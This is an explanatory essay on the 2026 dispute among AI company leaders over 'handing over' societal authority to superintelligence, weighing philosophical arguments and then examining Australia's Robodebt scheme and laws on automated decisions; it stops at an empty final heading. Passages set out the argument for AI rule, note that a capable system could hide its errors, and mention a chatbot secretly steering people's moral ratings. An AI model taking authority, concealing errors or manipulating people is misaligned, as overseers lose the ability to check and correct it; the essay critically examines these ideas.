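The case for letting people vote on an algorithm's values would be weaker if the algorithm judged values much better than they did. In November 2026, the leaders of several AI companies argued publicly about how much authority to give superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field. The most sweeping proposal, which the industry calls "handover", is to let such a system direct society.

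### What the companies' leaders said

The dispute peaked on 25 November, when the news site Axios published an article citing unnamed people familiar with discussions inside Anthropic. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported a consensus among some employees there that people will eventually find a safe way to give superintelligent systems authority, and that they should often do so rather than fight to keep control. The article called this a common view at the company but did not estimate how many employees held it.

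Someone can believe that AI will end up in charge and still hate the idea. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told a Harvard audience in October that the industry shares a "silent consensus" that this will happen. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said people agree that it is inevitable, which doesn't mean they think it is good. In Ruxandra Teslo's *Handing over humanity* (2026), an employee at a large AI company tells Teslo that rule by a benevolent AI is "not my preferred outcome" but that he can't see where else humanity will go.

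Axios also listed earlier remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

| When | Subject | What Amodei said |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | The economy | In one possible future, AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in humans, perhaps on a basis derived from human values |
| November 2024 | Research | AI systems could lead laboratories and order "humans or other AI systems around" |
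| February 2026 | Safety | People will want AI to take over in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" |
| February 2026 | Defence | Democracies may eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deploy them first |

These remarks show that he was willing to hand over some important decisions to AI, but not that he wanted it to govern. Axios noted that he had also expected people to want to keep control of many decisions, including some that AI would make better. His remark about research referred to AI replacing a professor who supervises students. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) quoted it without that context, which made it sound like a prediction about society as a whole.

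Rival executives had already spoken against handover without naming Anthropic. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote on 22 November that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", after an Anthropic employee announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis produced with Claude. IANS's *'Handover of society' to AI is risky as superintelligence is arriving* (2026) quotes him criticising the "lazy thinking" that superintelligence is inevitable and that safety is the only problem left. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that asking people to give up all control over the future in return for a cure for cancer would be "a terrible sales pitch".

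Amodei replied to Axios on the day the article appeared. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and wrote that neither efficiency nor security could justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". Constantin's *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (2026) quotes him as calling it "a terrible idea" to hand governance to AI, but describing his view as "mixed" on letting AI complete specific tasks, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. Mills's *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026) reports that he also accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products".

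Axios stood by its article, and a spokesperson told Newsweek that it "speaks for itself" and had covered Anthropic's response at length (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). Castro also notes that Altman had called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", the same words Amodei used.

Commentators disagreed about whether to believe Amodei's denial. In *Being Against Handoverism*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) found it consistent with Amodei's public record. He also called Axios's framing uncharitable, since anyone who uses an AI agent already lets it make some decisions. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) thought support for handover was a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Williams also cited Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 per cent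 of the AI safety community supports handover, though Teslo had moved to San Francisco only three weeks before her essay appeared. Mowshowitz has the better case about Amodei's published remarks, but Axios's main claim was about what some employees think, and Amodei's account of his own views doesn't refute that.

### Governing society and completing a task

Amodei's distinction works well for designing a cancer drug, because people have chosen the goal, trials can show whether the drug works, and a regulator can refuse to approve it. The distinction works less well when a task involves values that people disagree about. For example, a program that assigns every intensive-care bed in a city is completing a task, but it is also deciding which patients to treat first.

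Much of government consists of such tasks, including setting benefit payments, approving buildings and deciding which emergency calls to answer first. A city could give these tasks to AI one at a time, each for good reasons, and eventually have an AI government that nobody had voted for.

A more useful test is whether people set the aim and can take the task back. Many legislatures let a central bank set interest rates without their prior approval, but they write the law that defines the bank's aim and can change that law. By this test, an AI that designs drugs clearly isn't governing. An autonomous weapon is a harder case, because nobody can undo a shot that starts a war.

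### The argument from superior judgment

Mills summarises the thinking of "Amodei and others" as follows: if AI proves better than people at curing diseases or averting disasters, it would be irrational, and perhaps wrong, for people to insist on keeping control. Set out in full, the case for handing over authority is:

1. Some value judgments are better than others.
2. A sufficiently capable system could make better value judgments than people do.
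3. If people refuse to follow those judgments, some of them will die needlessly.
4. People should therefore give the system authority over such decisions.

Supporters compare giving authority to superhuman AI to using self-driving cars, which people should obviously do if the cars prove much safer. But the choice about cars depends mostly on a factual question, because nearly everyone agrees that fewer deaths are better. Suppose human drivers kill 30,000 people in cars and 10,000 pedestrians a year, while automated cars would kill 5,000 and 12,000. Switching would save 23,000 lives a year, but someone would have to decide whether that justifies 2,000 more pedestrian deaths. The argument for giving AI authority holds only if the AI would also make that decision better than people.

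### Moral realism and its rivals

Step 1 is hard to deny, because almost everyone thinks that a person who condemns slavery judges better than one who defends it. Philosophers disagree about what makes that judgment better, and their theories imply different things about what a superior machine could do.

| Theory | What moral judgments depend on | What a superior judge could do |
|---|---|---|
| Moral realism | Moral facts that hold whatever anyone thinks | Discover facts that people have missed |
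| Relativism | The standards of a particular society | Work out what those standards imply, once someone has chosen the society |
| Constructivism | What people would agree to under fair conditions | Predict the agreement, though perhaps only people can make it |
| Expressivism | Attitudes, which the judgments express | Help people make their attitudes consistent and better informed |
| Error theory | Moral facts that don't exist, so claims that acts are wrong are all false | Find no moral truths, because there are none |

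Some version of step 1 therefore survives under every theory except the last. Realism helps the argument most, because under realism a machine could be right even if every human disagreed with it.

But realism alone would not turn moral questions into technical ones, because moral facts could exist without any agreed way to establish them. People can treat a question as technical when they agree on what would count as an answer and can check it. Mathematicians could not prove the Riemann hypothesis for more than 150 years, but they agreed on what a proof was, so they could check one they would never have found themselves. By Hume's law, a proof that pedestrians' lives should count for more would need an evaluative premise, and people could reject the conclusion by rejecting that premise.

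If moral realism is true, the moral facts may also include a right of people to govern themselves, even badly. A perfect moral judge would then refuse the authority proposed for it in step 4. And in cases where Ruth Chang is right that neither option is better, the judge would have no best answer.

### How could anyone verify better judgment?

In *The Role of Humans in an AI-Powered World*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2025) wants to leave factual decisions to machines and conflicts of value to people. He would accept a machine's cancer diagnosis if it were more accurate than a doctor's, but sees no single right answer on immigration policy. A reader, Keith Douglas, asked what should happen when someone claims that a system is better at ethics or politics, since people once thought machines couldn't play chess at the highest level either.

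AI researchers usually test such claims with a benchmark, a set of questions and a way to score the answers. In *Metaethical perspectives on ‘benchmarking’ AI ethics* (2025), LaCroix and Luccioni argue that a benchmark for ethics is impossible. They say that researchers who try to build one assume moral realism without justifying it, and misuse moral dilemmas by treating them as questions with known correct answers.

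Their main example is a runaway trolley that will kill five people. In one version, a bystander can divert it onto a track where it will kill one person. In the other, the bystander can stop it only by pushing someone in front of it. A theory that counts only consequences recommends acting in both cases. A Kantian theory forbids the push, because pushing someone uses that person merely as a means. Most people say they would divert the trolley but not push anyone. Philosophers invented such cases to expose tensions between theories, so marking one answer correct in a benchmark means favoring one theory over another.

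LaCroix and Luccioni also mention that widely used datasets, including the image collection ImageNet, have an average labelling error rate of 3.3 per cent. Researchers can check a photograph's label by looking at the photograph again, but to check the label on a moral case they can only consult more moral opinions.

This makes superior judgment especially hard to detect. Suppose a panel of wise people labels 1,000 moral cases and a system agrees with 950 of the labels. The system scores 95 per cent whether it or the panel was wrong about the other 50. A machine that judged better than people would therefore seem to be mistaken in the cases where its judgment was better.

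The philosopher Sarah McGrath made a similar point about human moral experts in 2011. Anyone can check a weather forecaster's predictions against the weather, but there is no comparable independent check on a moral expert. Prewitt (2024), in *Will AI Improve Exponentially At Value Judgments?*, applies the point to AI and contrasts moral judgment with chess, where players have good reason to trust a program that keeps winning. He adds that if people come to defer to AI on moral questions, their opinions will drift towards what the AI predicts they are. The AI would then score higher on a test of predicting human moral opinion, even if its judgment hadn't improved.

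An AI might instead persuade people by explaining its reasons, but being persuaded is weak evidence that the persuader is right. Teng and colleagues' chatbot made people's moral ratings more lenient or more strict, depending on its secret instructions.

Researchers can test whether an AI system contradicts itself, gets the facts wrong or approves of obvious cruelty, so Prewitt goes too far when he says that efforts to measure AI's moral judgment will never reveal anything worth taking seriously. They could also train a model only on texts from before 1700 and see whether it condemned slavery. If it did, that would be impressive evidence that it could improve on the opinions it had learned from, but the researchers would be judging its answer by their own view of slavery. Such tests can reveal poor moral judgment and might give people some confidence in a system that does well, but they can't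 show that a system is right when it contradicts nearly everyone's considered opinion.

LaCroix and Luccioni recommend talking about "values" instead of "ethics", because it prompts people to ask whose values a system has. This is good advice for a company that describes its chatbot as "ethical". But it doesn't answer people who support handing authority to AI because they think a system could improve on everyone's values.

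### Does refusing better judgments cost lives?

Step 3 is true if the earlier steps are. But following good advice saves as many lives as obeying a good command, so people could get most of the benefit without giving up authority. Keeping a veto leads to more deaths only when people reject advice they should have taken or take too long to decide.

Suppose a health ministry and a system disagree about 100 decisions a year, and the system is right about 90 of them. If every mistake kills 100 people, always overruling the system causes 9,000 deaths a year and always obeying it causes 1,000, which is a powerful reason to obey. But if each of the system's ten mistakes kills more than 900 people, and the ministry's mistakes still kill 100 each, always overruling the system causes fewer deaths.

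The rare mistakes could easily be worse than the common ones. A single system that decided for every hospital would repeat its mistakes in all of them, and if people had given up their authority permanently, they could not correct the system. The ministry also needs to know that the system is right 90 times in 100. It can check this for predictions of how patients will respond to a drug, but not for judgments about which patients matter most.

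### Estlund's objection

Even if all this were known, the political philosopher David Estlund would reject the move to step 4. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), he accepts that some people know better than others what a government should do, but denies that this entitles them to rule. He calls the inference the "expert/boss fallacy". An expert may be correct, he writes, "but what makes you boss?" A doctor may know that a patient should stop smoking, but that doesn't entitle her to confiscate his cigarettes.

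Estlund argues that authority over people needs a justification that every reasonable point of view could accept. Reasonable people will disagree about who is wise, because any test of wisdom reflects somebody's values. A Catholic bishop and a utilitarian, for example, would use very different tests to judge whether a machine was wise enough to decide about abortion. Estlund thinks results matter as well as fairness, since a coin flip would be as fair as an election. In his view, democracy has authority partly because it tends to do better than chance, and because people can accept that claim without agreeing on who is wisest.

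Other philosophers judge authority by its results. Richard Arneson holds that nobody has a basic right to a share of power over others, and that the legitimate system is the one that produces the best outcomes over time. Jason Brennan argues that citizens shouldn't have to accept the decisions of an incompetent electorate, just as a defendant shouldn't have to accept the verdict of jurors who ignored the evidence. Their most powerful point is that the victims of bad decisions didn't consent to them either. For example, a child too young to vote may die because voters rejected a sensible vaccination policy.

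Supporters of handover could also use one of Estlund's own examples. After a plane crash, a flight attendant orders a passenger to help the injured. The passenger would be wrong to refuse, and Estlund thinks refusing doesn't release him from her authority. Refusing a system that could save millions might be just as wrong. But the attendant's authority lasts for an hour, and everyone can see what she is trying to do and agrees with it. None of this would be true of a permanent ruler with contested values.

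For now, both sides have reason to oppose handover. People who care only about results should want evidence that a ruler will do well and a way to remove one that doesn't, and no superintelligence has a record of governing. They would disagree with Estlund if someone found a way to verify that a superintelligence would govern well. Estlund seems right when people disagree about the aim, because those on the losing side deserve more than an assurance that the machine is wiser. But when nearly everyone shares the aim, as in preventing plane crashes, insisting on human control would be hard to defend if it led to many more deaths.

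Amodei's public position is close to Estlund's. He compared AI rule to autocracy and said greater efficiency would not justify it. The blogger Scott Alexander is more willing to accept AI rule. In a passage that Teslo quotes, he says that if people built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves it was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose its own direction "for itself and for humanity". Teslo asks how anyone could be satisfied of that, and what part the consent of most of humanity would play.

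A referendum could provide some consent, at least for authority that voters could later withdraw. A permanent transfer would also bind people who weren't yet born. Australia's Robodebt scheme raises the question of whether some decisions must stay with people even when a government wants to delegate them.

### Accepting a moral answer without understanding it

People could keep their authority but always do what the machine advised, which would be a form of moral deference. McGrath asked in 2009 why such deference seems odd. People readily take a doctor's word that a lump is harmless, but it is strange to believe that eating meat is wrong only because a reliable friend said so.

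Alison Hills, who discusses a case like this in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), thinks that someone who only has her friend's answer lacks understanding. If she understood why eating meat is wrong, she could explain it and work out what follows for leather or fishing. Without that understanding, she must ask again about each new case, and even if she does the right thing, she isn't responding to the reasons that make it right.

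In *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014), David Enoch argues that people who might wrong others should reduce that risk, which sometimes means deferring to a better judge. The argument is persuasive when other people would bear the consequences. If a minister knew that an adviser was much better than she was at judging whether a war is just, it would be self-indulgent to risk thousands of lives so that she could act on reasons she understood.

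Enoch's argument depends on the minister's ability to identify the better judge, which comes partly from her own moral understanding. If everyone deferred to the same system for 30 years, people might lose the ability to notice that it had begun to judge badly. Widespread deference carries this risk even if every answer so far has been correct, while a single act of deference does not.

Prewitt would let AI help someone explore a decision such as whom to marry, but not influence the part that no evidence can check. That rule is too strict, because people learn from good moral arguments, and an argument doesn't get worse because a machine produced it. The better rule is to ask for the reasons and test them on other cases before accepting the answer. If the reasons were too complicated for any human to follow, the only basis for accepting the answer would be trust in the system.

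### What greater capability could settle

More capable systems will settle some of this dispute. Trials and accident records can show whether AI doctors and drivers make fewer fatal mistakes than humans, which could remove much of the disagreement about tasks. Better forecasts could also show that some apparent conflicts of value are disagreements about what a policy would do.

A superhuman system might find a moral argument that nobody has thought of. If the argument convinced people who started from opposite views, and they stayed convinced after a rival system made the best case against it, they would have some reason to believe it. Such agreement would be weaker evidence than a mathematical proof, but human philosophers have rarely achieved it.

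Making an AI more capable can't settle whether better judgment gives anyone a right to rule, because Estlund's critics and defenders can agree on how good its judgment is and still disagree about that right. Greater capability may also make its values harder to check, since a cleverer system can find errors that people miss but can also hide its own more easily. The better the system is, the more lives people give up by refusing it authority, so the moral pressure to hand over authority would grow even if nobody had learned how to check its values.

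Mowshowitz thinks no AI company has a plan that avoids both handover and something at least as bad, except not building superintelligence at all. Five days after the Axios article, OpenAI proposed a partial version of that option. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but also say it is imperative to keep building smarter AI.

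Such a limit might delay cures for diseases that are killing people now. How many of these deaths people should accept to stay in control is a question of values, and the executives on both sides have no more standing to answer it than anyone else. The journalist Garrison Lovely objects in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (2026) that no one voted for the attempt to replace people with machines. The same objection applies to OpenAI's limit, since no one has voted on where to set it.

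## Australia's Robodebt scheme and the conditions for accountable delegation

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used an automated process, which became known as Robodebt, to identify people who seemed to have received too much in welfare benefits and demand the money back. The process calculated debts by simple division, and the government had no legal right to rely on the result. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the Federal Court judgment approving compensation, Justice Beach (2026) put the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion or more, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, or roughly A$2,000 each.

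In 2022, a new government set up a Royal Commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence. Its head, Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints her overview of how the scheme worked.

### How averaging created debts

Australian benefits depend on what a recipient earns each fortnight, so that people get help when they earn little. But the tax office's figures from employers covered longer periods, often a whole year. The Department of Human Services compared those figures with what recipients had declared and asked them to explain any difference. If a recipient didn't, the program divided the employer's figure evenly among the fortnights and recalculated their benefits as if they had earned the same amount in each.

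Suppose a student receives a benefit of $500 a fortnight from July to December, the first half of the Australian tax year, and earns nothing. She then graduates, stops claiming and starts a job that pays $2,000 a fortnight. Under simplified rules, a recipient can earn $100 a fortnight without losing any benefit, and the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar above that.

| Per fortnight | July to December (13 fortnights) | January to June (13 fortnights) |
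|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | $0 | $2,000 |
| Averaged earnings | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit received | $500 | $0 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | $50 | Not claiming |
| Apparent overpayment | $450 | $0 |

She owes nothing, but receives a bill for 13 × $450 = $5,850. A 10 per cent penalty raises it to $6,435.

Averaging is accurate for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. Peter Whiteford, who analysed the method for the Royal Commission, wrote in The Conversation that students were especially unlikely to have such steady earnings, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

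Even an honest reply could lead to a debt. The website showed people their employer's name and their total earnings, and asked them to confirm the information. The student's total of $26,000 was correct, so she might well have confirmed it. Nobody warned people that the program would then average the figure.

### Taking people out of the process

The department had compared tax and benefit records for years, but had treated a difference between them only as a reason to investigate. Officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest differences and the strongest signs of overpayment. An officer checked the file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, required the employer to supply exact pay details. From September 2016, the new system sent 20,000 notices a week.

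The government expected a package of welfare measures to save $1.7 billion over five years. Most of the savings were to come from Robodebt, and they depended on using few staff. The department left its compliance team's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. It also wrote to old addresses about benefits people had received up to five years earlier, although its website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. In trials in 2015, only about 40 per cent of people made contact. By late January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76 per cent of those who had been through the online process, had debts that relied on averaging.

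The Royal Commission found that there was "no meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification of debts" in this phase (AIhub, 2023). In IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, the lawyer Raymond Sun sums up the inquiry's message as "There should have been a human in the loop."

In 2015 the department also ran a manual version, in which staff did the work but still used the tax data to raise a debt if someone didn't reply. These staff would have sent the student the same bill. Earlier, officers had prevented such mistakes because they had to find out what someone had earned before claiming that she owed money.

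### The factual error and the value judgment

Officials made a factual error when they treated average earnings as evidence of what someone earned in a particular fortnight. They also assumed that a difference between two records usually meant an overpayment, and they overestimated the number and size of the debts they would find. Payslips could have corrected all these mistakes.

Deciding whether the department had to prove a debt or the recipient had to disprove it was a value judgment. Suppose 100 people don't reply to the department's letters. Forty were overpaid $1,500 each and 60 owe nothing, but averaging gives all of them a debt of $1,500. If the department has to prove each debt and makes no further inquiries, it gives up the $60,000 it is owed. If the recipients have to disprove their debts, it collects that $60,000 and another $90,000 that it isn't owed. Better data might change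 the number who owe money, but somebody still has to decide how bad it is to take $1,500 from a poor person by mistake, compared with failing to recover $1,500 for taxpayers.

The department could have avoided much of this conflict by checking with employers, which it already had the legal power to do. If checking cost $200 a case, the department would spend $20,000 to recover $60,000, and would take nothing from the other 60 people.

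The penalty also involved a judgment about the burden of proof. The law allowed it only if a recipient had failed to report a change in income, so imposing it amounted to an accusation of wrongdoing. Officials seem to have assumed that anyone with an averaged debt must have failed to report such a change.

Parliament had already made the main value judgment by tying benefits to people's actual income in each fortnight. Officials who disagreed could have asked for a new law. As the overview in Tasmanian Times points out, such a law would have had to change people's entitlements for past years, and would certainly have met opposition in parliament and outside it. Averaging gave the government the benefit of that change without having to face the opposition.

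### Five conditions for delegation

Robodebt is a useful test of five conditions that a government might have to meet before delegating a decision to software: the government has lawful authority, it gives the people affected reasons they can understand, those people have a working way to challenge the decision, someone can reverse it, and a named person answers for it.

The scheme lacked lawful authority from the start. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which oversaw welfare policy, advised that averaging might be inconsistent with the law. A briefing in February 2015 told the minister, Scott Morrison, that the plan would need legislation. By March, the proposal for Cabinet said that no legislation was needed and did not mention averaging. The law firm Clayton Utz concluded in a 2018 draft that averaging was not permissible, but the department neither had the draft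 finalised nor acted on it. The government stopped raising debts solely from averages in November 2019, two months after its Solicitor-General gave similar advice.

The requirement for understandable reasons would have been easy to meet. According to UTS's *Reflections on Government Robodebt Royal Commission response*, the letters didn't explain the debts, so people couldn't tell whether the debts were wrong. The student could have spotted the mistake immediately if her letter had said, "We have assumed that you earned $1,000 in every fortnight from July to December."

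When people challenged their debts, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal cancelled a number of them because an average couldn't prove what someone had earned. But the tribunal didn't publish decisions at this level, and Human Services didn't appeal against them. It obtained other evidence in the cases it had lost and kept using averages for everyone else. Such an appeal system protects people who have the confidence to appeal but leaves the faulty rule in use. A government that automates decisions therefore needs a way for one successful appeal to trigger a review of similar cases.

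The government could always reverse the debts but had little wish to do so. In January 2017, after newspapers reported many wrong debts, the department paused the online system to fix problems. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, then reported that the system's rules accurately reflected the law, and the department resumed. When Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated it as zero, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule on averaging, which helped it to keep the other debts.

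An outside reviewer who depends on the agency under review for information can end up protecting it and making things worse. The Ombudsman approved the scheme after Social Services officials gave his office a false explanation of the 2014 legal advice, and ministers then cited his report as proof that the scheme was lawful.

### Who answered for the scheme

The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which published its findings in March 2026. Its report, *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), found that two senior officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell of Human Services had intentionally misled officers of Social Services while they were preparing the Cabinet proposal in 2015, and Serena Wilson of Social Services had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The investigators sent neither case to prosecutors, because key admissions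 the two had made to the investigation were inadmissible in a criminal court and the remaining evidence was too weak. Both had already retired from the public service, according to The Point (2026).

The anti-corruption commission cleared the other four, including Morrison, who was prime minister from 2018 to 2022. Morrison (2026) said this cleared him of the Royal Commission's allegation that he had misled Cabinet. In 2024, the Public Service Commission separately found that 12 current and former officials had breached the public service's code of conduct.

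Corruption findings are a narrow form of accountability. The findings against Withnell and Wilson were for deceiving colleagues and the Ombudsman. Making recipients disprove their debts could have done just as much harm if everyone involved had been honest about it, but a corruption investigation isn't meant to judge policy. Voters can punish ministers for such a decision, but only if they know about it. The Coalition government responsible for Robodebt won elections in 2016 and 2019, before the facts had come out.

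The court case also ended without a ruling on individual responsibility. The victims had used documents from the Royal Commission to add a claim of misfeasance in public office, which requires officials to have known they were acting unlawfully or to have been recklessly indifferent to whether they were. The government settled for up to $548.5 million, on top of $112 million from an earlier settlement. Beach approved the deal and called the scheme "an abrogation of ministerial responsibility and competent oversight". Most people who repaid an unlawful debt can take a fixed $1,750 or ask for an individual assessment, which may include up to $50,000 for psychiatric illness. Close relatives can claim for their own psychiatric illness if a debt contributed to someone's death. Taxpayers will fund the individual payments, the last of which are due in July 2028, almost nine years after the government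 gave up averaging.

The New Daily (2026) puts the cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion. That is roughly the sum of the unlawful debts and the two settlements, so it probably includes money the government was never entitled to. Even so, the scheme was meant to save money and instead led to refunds, two settlements and a Royal Commission.

### Accuracy and the right to decide

A more accurate program would have avoided most of this harm, but using it to make the decisions wouldn't necessarily have been legitimate. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) argue in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* that people who write about automated decisions often confuse legitimacy with public acceptance, fairness, accuracy, expertise or efficiency. Fairness, for example, concerns how people use power over others, so a debate about making a system fair can take for granted that its owners should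 have that power.

They think automation needs a new justification if it changes who holds power or what they can do with it, but not every new program needs fresh approval. A company that already has the right to choose its staff may keep that right when it uses software to screen applicants. Boston's bus-routing program arguably didn't change who held power or what they could do with it, but Robodebt changed what the department could do. The department's power to recover debts it had established became, in effect, a power to demand money from anyone who couldn't prove they didn't owe it.

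Stone and Mittelstadt consider three possible sources of legitimacy. Consent often fails because automated systems are hard to understand and people can't avoid them. An unemployed person who refuses to let the department assess her income loses the benefit she lives on. They think public reason, which requires principles that everyone could accept, has a role but leaves many questions open. They are cautiously optimistic about democratic authorisation.

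An elected government's Cabinet approved Robodebt as part of the budget, but the proposal left out averaging and the legal problem. Ministers can't authorise what officials have kept from them, so Cabinet's approval didn't amount to democratic authorisation of averaging. Even a fully informed Cabinet couldn't have overridden the law that parliament had passed.

### The non-delegable core

Some writers think there are decisions that a government may not hand to software even with a law that allows it. Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, call these the "non-delegable core". It covers government decisions that meet any of four criteria:

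- They determine fundamental rights.
- They use coercive power.
- They have irreversible consequences.
- They need moral judgment about the circumstances, of a kind that nobody can fully specify in advance.

For these decisions, Engin and colleagues argue that a human must be present in the act of deciding, not just supervise from a distance or review results afterwards. Their argument is about responsibility, and they leave open how good a machine's judgment might be, whereas Weizenbaum wanted to keep certain tasks from computers because they lacked wisdom. Engineers can make a program "answerable", meaning that others can log its outputs and inspect its reasoning. But Engin and colleagues think only people and human institutions can be accountable, because a program can't bear responsibility. Authority also has to pass from the public through a chain of people, and a chain that ends in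 a program doesn't lead to anyone who can be held accountable for the decision.

If they are right, better software can't shrink the core. It may make the core harder to protect, because the better a system performs, the harder it is for an official to justify disagreeing with it. Software's superior judgment would then be a reason to take more care over who answers for decisions.

One of the three objections Engin and colleagues answer is that people write the rules, so whatever a program does under those rules is a human decision. They reply that no one can write adequate rules for these decisions beforehand, and that people who write a rule haven't decided a case they never imagined. Another objection is that a second AI system could oversee the first. They reply that this lengthens the chain without adding anyone who can take responsibility.

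The answer about rules works for the criterion of moral judgment, but not for all the others. Recovering a debt uses coercive power, yet the law can specify how much someone owes once the department has their payslips. The same is true of most tax bills and parking fines. If coercion alone put a decision in the core, an official would have to decide each of these cases personally, which seems excessive. Engin and colleagues leave the boundary in areas such as welfare to later work. A sensible boundary would let software do the arithmetic and let people decide whether to treat silence as proof, accuse someone of misreporting or take money from a person in crisis.

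They cite Robodebt as an example of what goes wrong when an agency removes human review. The case supports their point about responsibility, since it took a Royal Commission to establish who had done what. It is weaker evidence that a human must make each decision, because the manual version used the same flawed averaging rule. A person who had to answer for that rule and defend it in public might have protected more people than an officer approving each letter.

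The core also has a second level, for harm that shows only across many decisions. A welfare system might make thousands of decisions that each look acceptable while steadily disadvantaging one group. For such cases, Engin and colleagues require continuous monitoring by an institution with the power to correct the pattern. Under Robodebt, one cancelled debt could have been a clerical mistake, but a monitor who saw the tribunal cancel many debts for the same reason would have known that the rule was wrong.

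### Are officials any better?

The third objection, which Engin and colleagues call the strongest, is that a well-designed algorithm can be more consistent than officials and easier to inspect and challenge. It comes from Cary Coglianese and David Lehr, legal scholars who defended government agencies' use of machine learning, and from Jon Kleinberg and colleagues.

The ease of auditing software deserves a lot of weight. Two officers may treat the same file differently because one is tired or dislikes the applicant, and neither may know it. Asking them why doesn't help much, since people often sincerely give reasons that aren't the real ones. With a program, an auditor can change one detail, such as the applicant's sex, and run the case again. She can also test the program on 10,000 invented people before it affects any real ones. If someone had run the student's case through Robodebt, the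 error would have been obvious within minutes.

Robodebt's consistency eventually helped its victims. Because the department applied one rule to everyone, a single legal finding against the rule undermined all the debts that depended on it, and the government could identify who was due a refund. If hundreds of officers had each made their own bad guesses, lawyers would have had to argue the cases separately, and most people would probably never have got their money back.

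But a program is only easy to inspect if outsiders can see it. The department's documents made it virtually impossible for people to work out how it had calculated their debts. Coglianese, Lehr and Kleinberg could fairly reply that government secrecy caused this problem, and that publishing the rules would have fixed it.

Engin and colleagues accept that consistency and easier inspection are real gains, but reply that these improve what a system does without settling who answers for it. That is true, though it doesn't show that responsibility should always come first. Suppose that, out of 100,000 cases, officials would wrongly bill 8,000 people and a program 2,000. Insisting on officials would mean 6,000 more wrong bills, and the people who receive them might reasonably prefer the program, especially if they could appeal to someone with the power to cancel a debt.

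The two concerns are usually compatible. The program could calculate the debts, a named official could answer for its rules and error rate, and trained staff could decide disputed cases. The concerns conflict only when a decision needs a person's judgment from the start, such as whether to remove a child from her family. Records of past decisions in such cases don't reliably show which were right, so it is much harder to check whether the program makes fewer mistakes.

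### What the law requires

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, including that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions. Agencies would have to offer a clear path to review, explain in plain language how the process works, and make their rules and algorithms available to independent experts. The commission also suggested giving a new or existing body the power to audit these systems for fairness and usability as well as technical faults.

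According to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*, the government accepted 56 of the 57 recommendations, at least in principle, and said it would consider both the framework and the auditor. An April 2026 opinion article in The New Daily said neither had followed. It also described a newer automated assessment in which a successful appeal leads only to a fresh assessment by the same system. If this is accurate, people can challenge a result, but the reviewer has no power to reverse it.

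Carney, in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, is less dismissive. He had served on the tribunal, and his critical article helped prompt the 2018 legal advice. He thinks the reforms protect individual rights better and might help with wider harms, but do little about the structural causes. His assessment seems fair, because a right to appeal doesn't remove the pressure on officials to find savings.

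Since 2018, Article 22 of the European Union's data protection regulation has given people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or a law with suitable safeguards authorises it. In the first two cases, people must still at least be able to give their own view, contest the decision and get a human to intervene.

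The word "solely" could have made this rule easy to avoid, since an organisation might just have someone click "approve". The EU's Court of Justice limited that tactic in a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. SCHUFA argued that it only produced a score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The same year, an Amsterdam appeal court heard the case of drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had been involved, but the court wasn't satisfied that their role was more than symbolic.

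A mobile phone company refused an Austrian woman a contract costing about ten euros a month because an automated check had rated her credit as too poor. In 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the company had used her data to reach that result, and that giving her a complex formula wouldn't be enough. The court suggested that an explanation could include how different data would have changed the outcome, which is information the Robodebt student needed.

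The EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems, including those that public authorities use to grant or reclaim benefits, to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must understand a system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, and be able to override or stop the system. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A 2026 amendment postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as welfare and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

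The AI Act probably wouldn't have covered Robodebt, because it isn't meant to apply to programs that only follow rules written entirely by people. Article 22 of the GDPR applies to automated processing of any kind. Under it, the government would have needed a law that authorised the automated decisions and protected people's interests, and Australia had no law that allowed averaging. For welfare decisions, the older rule therefore covers simple programs that the newer one leaves out, even though they can do as much damage as sophisticated ones.

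### A person who only approves

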